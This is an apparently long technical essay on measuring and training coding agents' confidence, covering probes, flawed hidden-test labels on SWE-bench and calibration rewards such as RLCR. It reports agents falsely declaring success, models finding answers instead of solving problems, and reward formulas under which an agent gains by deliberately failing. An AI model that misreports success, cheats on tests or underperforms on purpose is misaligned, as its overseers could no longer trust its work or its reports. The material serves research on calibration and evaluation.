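A developer with access to a model's output probabilities could try to measure its certainty directly instead of relying on what it states. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 23 such measures, including some based on disagreement among repeated attempts and some supplied by another model. They tested four open-weight code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of short Python problems. The best measure for each combination of model and problem set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but it was not the same measure each time.

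Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a program is correct, because a program can be wrong as a whole while every piece of it looks normal. In one example, a program needed to compare every pair of items in a list but compared only neighbours. Each line was ordinary Python, and the model was about as certain of the program as of a correct solution. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 problems, the programs that two of the models were most certain of passed less often than average. Of the 10% of programs in which CodeLlama was most certain, none passed, although about seven would have if certainty had been unrelated to correctness. None passed in the same group for Qwen2.5-Coder, where about nine would have been expected to.

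Rescaling the certainty measures greatly improved their calibration, but the highest skill score was only 0.04, barely better than always stating the base rate. Larger models may do better. None of these models could run its code or respond to errors, as an agent can.

Acting on weak signals can also do harm. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) had three small code models rewrite programs whenever the models' estimated uncertainty was high. In five of six configurations, this lowered the success rate by 3 to 10 percentage points because the rewriting broke more correct programs than it fixed incorrect ones.

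### Browser agents that stop too soon

Agents that operate websites often finish without giving a probability of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested six agents on the same tasks on normal and altered websites. By the paper's classification, in 75% of the failures on the altered sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, so premature finishing was not confined to the older systems in the other studies.

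The authors searched the final reasoning behind these premature endings, including those of three further agents that saw only screenshots. In about three quarters of cases, the reasoning contained words such as "saved" or "success", which suggests that the agent was claiming success and not just declaring the run finished.

Among the common alterations, forged messages that an action had worked did the most damage. Agents failed 70% of the runs that contained one. They could have discovered the problem by checking the order or the account again, since the study included only alterations that a competent user could detect and work around. The alterations also lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average of 23 points for the agents on the full set. These failure rates come from deliberately deceptive websites, so they are weak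 evidence of how often agents finish too soon on ordinary ones.

### What a model's internal activity contains

The poor results so far could mean that models have no information about their failures, or that they have some but don't use it when they state their confidence. Researchers test this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether the answer will be correct, from the numbers inside a model as it works.

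*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applied a probe to a model that forecasts events. Forecasts the model made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence came true 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. That alone doesn't show that the probe found extra information, because rescaling the stated confidence could have had the same effect.

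Two other studies offer more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect internal signs of error. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted both a model's accuracy and its stated confidence from its internal activity, but the two predictions used almost unrelated patterns. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a clear internal trace when a model was reasoning from corrupted material, but the model's stated confidence reflected only whether its final answer looked plausible.

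The evidence closest to real coding work comes from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* by Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), who recorded the internal activity of two open-weight models during 22,714 runs on 1,231 software tasks. They ran the tests after every edit and trained probes to predict the results from this activity. On tasks the probes had not seen, the AUROC reached 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. Probes trained on shuffled results scored 0.50, so the method wasn't creating the pattern. Some probes could also predict, better than chance, the results of edits the agent would make about 25 steps later.

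An AUROC of 0.83 is much higher than anything in Kaddour's table, but the probes had an easier problem. They could score higher by recognising easy tasks, or by detecting how far a run had progressed, because the code fails its tests at the start of every run and can pass only after an edit. The shuffled results don't rule out either explanation.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates task difficulty from the quality of a particular answer, though for question answering and an unusual type of model. The model's internal activity early in its reasoning added little to a measure of how hard the question was, but it still helped distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect answer to the same question.

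### How much training could bring out

Models can be trained to state some of this hidden information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaced the confidence that models had stated on factual questions with a probe's estimates, then trained the original models on the result. The models then stated well-calibrated confidence without the probe. The study covered only questions with short, checkable answers and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works for a patch that took fifty steps.

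For coding agents, the estimates in Kaddour's table have an AUROC of 0.51–0.64, while Silva's probes reach up to 0.83. The gap roughly indicates the room for improvement, but probably overstates it, since the models and tasks differ and part of the probes' success may come from task difficulty. The room for improvement in calibration is much clearer, since lowering every estimate would remove much of the error.

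Some failures may leave no sign inside the model. In the experiment on factual questions, neither the probe nor the newly trained models detected wrong answers that a model gave consistently. Mehta found that coding agents repeat the same misreading of a bug report, which suggests that such errors are common in software work too.

In other cases the agent hasn't seen evidence that its work failed. An agent that accepts a forged success message has no grounds for doubt until it reloads the page. Running tests reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent's own passing check had covered the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of the patches still failed those tests.

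Training could help with missing evidence if it changes what agents check before they state their confidence. A reward for accurate confidence would favour the reviewer that traced the Open Library bug to its source over the one that trusted the patch, if training includes enough cases where checking further changes the estimate.

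## Using hidden tests as the ground truth

To reward an agent for judging its work accurately, a developer needs to know whether each attempt succeeded. For software, the developer usually finds out by running all of the task's hidden tests. Programmers originally wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix before adding it to a project.

### From an accepted fix to a label

A typical task starts as a pull request, a set of changes that someone proposed and a project accepted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the code to its state before the fix, and builds a sandbox where the tests can run. The task is usable only if the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied.

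The agent sees the old code and the bug report. It can run the project's existing tests and any it writes, but the pull request's tests stay out of its workspace. The project's history also has to end before the fix, because later entries may contain the answer. After the agent submits, two groups of tests run. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls them fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, as evidence that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests already passed and must keep passing, as evidence that nothing else broke.

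The label is normally all-or-nothing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, instead rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passes, on competition-style problems. For self-assessment, a fractional label changes the question, because a confidence of 0.9 then means that the agent expects 90% of the tests to pass. That can be badly misleading for bug fixes. If the Open Library bug had three fail-to-pass tests and 97 pass-to-pass tests, an empty submission would score 0.97. (Fractions make more sense for reports on partly finished work, a later topic.)

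Wu and colleagues also had no pull requests to use, because language models had written their problems. They ran several models' solutions on each test input and treated the most common output as correct. On an existing problem collection, a vote among eight solutions was right 94.7% of the time. A human audit of 150 of the new tasks found 87.3% accuracy.

Even a small rate of test errors matters when a program must pass every test to be rewarded. If each of ten tests has an independent 5.3% chance of expecting the wrong output, a correct program would fail at least one of them 42% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in badly worded problems, which would make the figure lower. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed reduces the effect of these errors, because one bad test in ten lowers a correct program's reward by only a tenth.

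### The agent learns to predict the suite

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, 40 of them correct, and the hidden test suite passes 20% of the incorrect patches and fails 10% of the correct ones.

| | Suite passes | Suite fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The suite passes 48 patches, but only 36 of them (75%) are right. An agent perfectly calibrated to this suite has an average confidence of 48%, although only 40% of its patches are right. The developer won't notice this overconfidence, because the calibration error is computed from the same labels and comes out as zero.

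For a single patch that has a probability q of being right, the agent earns the most reward by stating the chance that the suite will pass it:

confidence = 0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

A patch that is certainly wrong gets a confidence of 0.2, and one that is certainly right gets 0.9. The agent overstates its correctness when q is below two thirds, most of all on the worst patches, and understates it when q is above two thirds. The patches keep the same ranking. A developer who knew both error rates could recover q by subtracting 0.2 from the confidence and dividing by 0.7.

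This correction only works if the suite errs equally often on all kinds of patches. If some kinds of wrong patch nearly always pass and the agent can recognise them, it gets the most reward by stating a confidence near 1.0 for them. Those patches then rank above correct ones that the suite might fail, and rescaling the confidence cannot fix the order.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured false passes on SWE-bench Verified by writing stronger tests. They had language models write tests for untested code near each fix. The models then produced plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

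One task in Django, a web framework, required converting a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

Two other studies found slightly higher rates with different methods. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used for training. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. By that rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained unclear. The rule misses incomplete fixes, so the true share is probably higher.

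The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) found inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, while Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500. The measured error rate evidently depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the tests.

In the worked example, 25% of the passing patches are wrong, which is close to these measurements. But that share also depends on how often the agent writes correct patches. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared test suites with official verdicts on programming-contest problems. On the hardest problems, 63% of the GPT-4o programs that passed an existing suite were correct, compared with 18% for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Stronger tests raised these figures to 82% and 56%. A developer therefore can't measure how often passing work is correct for one agent and assume the same rate for another.

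### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also require details that the agent has no way of knowing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, but even if the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

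OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, including tasks whose tests are too weak or too strict.

Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from the same benchmark, so bad tests may explain some of the overconfidence they measured, but probably not all of it. The agents' confidence after the work exceeded their success rate by 34 to 55 percentage points, and only 30 of those points would disappear if every broken task had wrongly failed a correct patch.

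*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for overly strict tests automatically. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. The models jointly flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. On tasks whose status was already known, they caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. One flagged task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the description.

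Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, so some of the 61% probably passed only because the tests were looser and may not be correct.

Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% had a test that rejects some correct fix, though such a test may still accept most correct fixes. These flaws were more common in tasks that looked hard. In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *The Verification Horizon* also reports that never-solved tasks are much more likely to be low quality.

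### What wrong labels do to training

Flawed tests can reward bad work by passing it or penalise good work by failing it. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on original tasks and on an equal number of audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model scored 2.4 percentage points higher on Verified and 2.7 higher on Pro after training on the audited tasks. Only removing the tasks the model never solved brought no such gain. Most of the flawed tasks in that group were already harmless, because the model learns nothing from a task it always fails.

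Tasks that the agent never solves would probably do harm if self-assessment were also rewarded. Failed attempts can state different confidences, and the one with the lowest confidence earns the most reward. If a task's tests reject every reasonable fix, the agent would therefore keep learning to doubt correct work. This is a prediction, since Zhang and colleagues didn't train on confidence, but it is a good reason to audit never-solved tasks before adding the self-assessment reward.

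It is less clear whether training with stronger tests improves the work itself. When Zhang et al. added tests that caught a quarter of the false passes, the trained model's benchmark scores did not detectably change. He et al. saw some benefit on 105 contest problems. A model trained with their stronger tests solved 39.4% on the first try, compared with 37.0% after training with weaker tests and 38.5% before training.

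Stronger tests can change the labels even when the agent stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' study, average reward fell by about 13 points on the tasks that received new tests. An agent that was well calibrated to the old tests would be about 13 points overconfident on those tasks under the new tests.

### Tests that the agent can see or guess

Passing hidden tests is evidence of a correct solution only if the agent had to solve the problem to pass them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard problems, frontier models often obtained the answer instead of working it out. Nearly all the models tried this even in an environment where the answer could not leak.

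Confidence training is especially damaged when an agent can find the answer, because the agent can then correctly predict a pass without assessing its code. It learns nothing it can use on a real task, where there is no answer to find.

A model's memory of its training data can also affect whether it passes hidden tests. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A model without that memory could write an equally good fix and fail, so the label partly reflects what each model saw in training.

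### Repairing the labels

Adding tests catches more wrong patches but can also reject more correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 Verified tasks, found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the original fix, and had to revise or remove those tests before reporting their results. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) offers a way to check whether a test suite accepts wrong patches or rejects correct ones, by running it on several of each for the same bug.

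Repairing the description is sometimes better than changing the tests. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the bug report when they could do so without giving away the solution. On the repaired tasks, the untrained model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. Adding one sentence raised one task from zero passes to seven. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met their standard, and they removed the other tasks.

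Another option is to use two test suites that different people or models wrote independently. If each had the error rates in the worked example and their errors were independent, both suites would pass 35 of the 100 patches, and 93% of those would be correct. But at least one suite would reject 19% of the correct patches, so an agent calibrated to the joint verdict would now slightly understate how often it is correct. It may be more useful to have people review the roughly 26 patches on which the suites disagree. Two suites based on the same original fix are likely to share errors, which would reduce the benefit.

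People can audit a sample of patches to estimate the error rates needed to correct the agent's confidence. The sample has to include failed patches, because checking only the passes would miss the four correct patches that the suite rejected. It also has to be fairly large, since even with the 150 tasks in the X-Coder audit, the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. Reviewers make mistakes too. When two of Zhang's co-authors independently checked 15 patches that the audit had classified as false passes, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

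Ma, Mikek and colleagues replace tests with mathematical proof. A formal specification describes what the fix must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it for every input the specification covers. This includes inputs that tests might miss, but the specification itself can be wrong or incomplete. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit.

### Learned graders

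A developer can also train a separate model to grade the work. SWE-RM, built by Shum and colleagues, reads the full record of an attempt and estimates the probability that the attempt solved the task. It learned from attempts labelled by their fail-to-pass results. On Verified, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78 and its ECE between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on which agent it graded. Part of that AUROC may come from recognising easy tasks. Good calibration required a lot of training data. A version trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.48, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

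Adding SWE-RM's score to the test reward raised an agent's success rate on Verified from 51.8% to 54.8%. On Terminal Bench, another benchmark for agents, training with a poorly calibrated grader gave a success rate of 15%, compared with 30% for training with tests alone. (Graders for work that has no tests raise further problems, which come later.)

SWE-RM's calibration is also measured against hidden tests, so the figures show how well it predicts test results, not how well it recognises correct work. A learned grader can still correct for some arbitrary errors in the tests. The record of an attempt doesn't show that a hidden test requires "0-0-0", so the grader will tend to score a correct patch for that task much like other patches that look equally good. But if the training suites rarely include unusual inputs, the grader will learn to give high scores to patches that mishandle them.

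## Rewarding accurate confidence alongside correct answers

Once the tests have produced a label, the developer needs a formula that turns the label and the stated confidence into a reward. Damani and colleagues based their formula on the Brier score and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They tested it on factual questions and mathematics, using an answer key instead of hidden tests. Almost all the evidence on such formulas comes from short-answer tasks like these rather than code.

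### Why stating the true probability pays

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average error only by stating the true probability. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the developer penalised the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%.

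RLCR subtracts the squared error from the usual reward for a correct answer:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a true success probability of 0.7, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

In general the average reward is p² − (q − p)². A model that states its true probability therefore receives p² on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, stating the true probability gives the highest average reward, and that among answers with accurate confidence, the one most likely to be correct receives the most. The second result fails if the calibration term can outweigh the reward for correctness, because a model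 may then receive more reward by failing deliberately (the next section covers this). The theorem also shows only which behaviour receives the most reward, and training may not produce that behaviour.

### From rewards to updates

The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence, each between its own tags. A small extra reward encourages it to follow this format. Damani and colleagues give an example question about who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The model with ordinary training named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also named the wrong person, but it wrote in its analysis that the name wasn't well known in the field and gave a confidence of 25%.

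As in ordinary training, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here over 32 responses to the same question. A group of four is enough to show the effect:

| Response | RLCR reward | Difference from average | Difference under ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.74 | +0.50 |
| Correct, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
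| Wrong, confidence 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.89 | −0.50 |

The size of the difference sets the strength of the update, so the confident error gets the strongest push of the four.

Many versions of this algorithm also divide the differences by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues left that step out and think that doing so may help when the model is extremely miscalibrated. With the division, a group of wrong answers split between confidences of 0.10 and 0.12 would produce as strong an update as a group split between 0.1 and 0.9.

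### Results on questions and mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of these from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. The other contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE on tests similar to the training data, then the averages on other datasets (six for the HotpotQA models, five for the mathematics models).

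| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
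| Mathematics, ordinary plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was well within the margin of error of about three points. RLCR also improved discrimination. The model with ordinary training gave nearly every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

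The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. It performs competitively on familiar material, and on mathematics it ranked answers much better than RLCR did. However, it generalized less well to other datasets, and the developer has to train and run two large models.

RLCR's calibration on unfamiliar questions was better than the alternatives but still poor. The HotpotQA model answered 12% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of CommonsenseQA's questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.30. The SimpleQA error must be mostly overconfidence and the CommonsenseQA error mostly underconfidence, since a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by 30 points. Its confidence evidently changed much less than its accuracy between the two datasets. The model with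 ordinary training had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was close to certain of every answer and most of its answers there were correct.

The gain also varied with the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. A developer who needs short outputs could accept the higher ECE.

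The analyses stayed generic on mathematics, so Damani and colleagues added a warm-up before reinforcement learning, training the model on 500 solutions with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on the other datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer tags. A one-line instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so the warm-up had mostly harmed the model's reporting of answers rather than its ability to find them.

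### A harsher penalty for false certainty

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squared error with logarithms. A correct answer earns log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). The average, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), is also highest when q equals p, so this rule is proper too. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under the Brier score. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 would incur an infinite penalty, so the method clips confidence slightly short of 0 and 1.

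The method also trains only how the model states its confidence. The model answers the question first, and training treats that answer as fixed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ECE of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe of the model's internal activity was as well calibrated but ranked answers slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.82. Two Qwen2.5 models ended with a higher ECE, between 0.13 and 0.15.

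Without further training, the Llama model had an ECE of 0.11 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.45 for the original model. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE didn't improve, but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

These results don't show that the logarithmic score works better than the Brier score, because the models, the data and the trained parts of the response all differed from RLCR's. Damani and colleagues compared the two directly on HotpotQA by changing only the scoring rule. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version on both. In some cases, the logarithmic score also rewards a model more for failing deliberately than for trying to answer correctly, so the Brier score looks like the safer choice when one reward covers both the answer and the confidence.

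### Answering only above a threshold

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI proposed putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

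The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. A mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. The proposal was for evaluations including SWE-bench, the set of software tasks from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. At a threshold of 0.5, an agent that submitted a patch with a 20% chance of passing would lose 0.6 points on average, whereas under ordinary scoring it would gain 0.2 points.

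Training with one fixed threshold teaches a model little about its confidence beyond whether it is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned half a point for declining to answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. When they later made it answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach one model to handle all thresholds by putting a random one in each training prompt. But the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too much even when the prompt set no penalty for mistakes.

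*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the division by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and six are wrong, the division gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. Without the division, each wrong answer gets −0.5 when the penalty is 1 and −2.5 when it is 9. The division therefore removes the threshold's effect on the update, except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which were rare.

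Without the division, however, the huge penalties at high thresholds could dominate training. He and colleagues therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision unchanged. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight sets of mathematics, science and factual questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, so it was still wrong about one time in five when told to answer only if it was 90% sure.

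Wu and colleagues found another way around the problem, which also shows what the Brier reward is doing. The model states one confidence q, and the trainer works out how it would have scored at every threshold, assuming that it answers wherever t is below q and declines elsewhere. They first rescaled the scores to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and 2t − 1 for declining, which keeps the same thresholds. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then

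2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

This is exactly the RLCR reward. A model that maximises it gets the best average result across users with every possible tolerance for mistakes, all weighted equally. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a clipped logarithmic reward instead.

### Where accuracy and calibration conflict

The RLCR theorem rules out conflict between rewarding correct answers and rewarding accurate confidence only for a model that has already found the best behaviour. During training, there are two sources of conflict.

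RLCR rewards a model less than ordinary training does for improving on tasks it usually fails. If a calibrated model succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p² under RLCR and p in ordinary training. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 to the average reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 in ordinary training. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 0.09 under RLCR, compared with 0.05 in ordinary training.

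The other source is that training uses a single number to update the whole response. If seven wrong answers have a stated confidence of 0.8 and an eighth has 0.1, the eighth scores far above the group's average. Training then makes its low confidence more likely, as it should, but also its wrong answer and faulty reasoning. Likewise, a correct answer with low confidence can score below the average of a group of confident correct answers, and training then makes that correct answer less likely.

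Developers can avoid this by applying the calibration reward only to the words that express confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this on HotpotQA, starting from the model with ordinary training and updating only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53. The model had learned little more than its own base rate, since its Brier score of 0.24 is what it would get by stating 0.62 every time. Separate updates can do better, as the *Rewarding Doubt* model reached an AUROC of 0.86. Damani and colleagues suspect that their model was a poor starting point after ordinary training.

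Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, measured larger losses of accuracy under RLCR and tried to reduce them by asking for a second number. The model states a confidence r in its reasoning as well as a confidence q in its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty:

- for a correct answer, a multiple of (q − r)², which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning
- for a wrong answer, a multiple of r², which discourages confidence in the reasoning that led to it

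They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six sets of other questions.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy, ordinary | Mathematics accuracy, RLCR | Mathematics accuracy, RL-ARC | ECE elsewhere, RLCR | ECE elsewhere, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
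| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The Llama model's loss of more than seven points under RLCR is too large to dismiss, and RL-ARC recovered over half of it. The differences for the two Qwen models are small and may be noise, particularly as two of the mathematics sets have only 30 problems each. For the Llama model, the conflict didn't extend to unfamiliar questions, which it answered more accurately after RLCR than after ordinary training (42.1% against 40.5%).

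With both penalties in place, RL-ARC's reward is no longer proper. If both multiples were 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating about 58%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so rewarding understatement can improve their ECE without helping them recognise their errors. The AUROC on those questions was the same under both methods for two of the three models, and rose only from 0.66 under RLCR to 0.69 under RL-ARC for the third.

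### A weak result on code

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test of RLCR on programming, using Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with unit tests. The ECE was 0.53 after RLCR, barely better than the 0.56 after ordinary training, and accuracy was 27% compared with 29%. On medical diagnosis, the same method lowered the ECE from 0.34 to 0.02.

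The method worked better when the model wrote three different programs in one response, stated a confidence for each, and was rewarded on all three. The first program was correct 48% of the time, and its ECE was 0.37. A model that wrote three programs without the calibration reward was just as accurate but had an ECE of 0.54, so the higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration. But on HotpotQA, asking for three answers raised the ECE from 0.13 to 0.31. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1 even when none of the answers was likely to be right.

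An ECE of 0.37 is still far too high for anyone to rely on the stated confidence. Each MBPP problem also involves writing just one short function, which is much simpler than finding and fixing a bug across several files.

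## When an agent can make its own prediction come true

Proper scoring rules rely on the forecaster having no control over the outcome, as when a weather forecaster predicts rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person using the forecast can influence the event. A coding agent violates that assumption because it writes the patch whose success it predicts. It can submit an empty patch, state a confidence of 0 that the patch will succeed, and be right every time.

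A prediction can change the result even when the agent is trying its best. A manager who reads a low prediction may cancel the run, which then fails. The right reward formula can remove the incentive to fail deliberately, but it usually can't stop a prediction from affecting the work.

### When deliberate failure pays

Suppose the developer gives the calibration term a weight k:

R = y − k(q − y)²

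As before, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and q is the stated confidence. RLCR uses k = 1. An agent that has a probability p of succeeding, and states it honestly, earns on average

p − k × p(1 − p)

An empty patch with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so deliberate failure pays whenever the honest average is negative.

| Weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
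| k = 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.375 | 0.72 |
| k = 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| k = 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |

At k = 1 the average is p², so the agent always does better by trying. For larger weights, it does better by trying only when p is above 1 − 1/k, which is 50% at k = 2 and 80% at k = 5.

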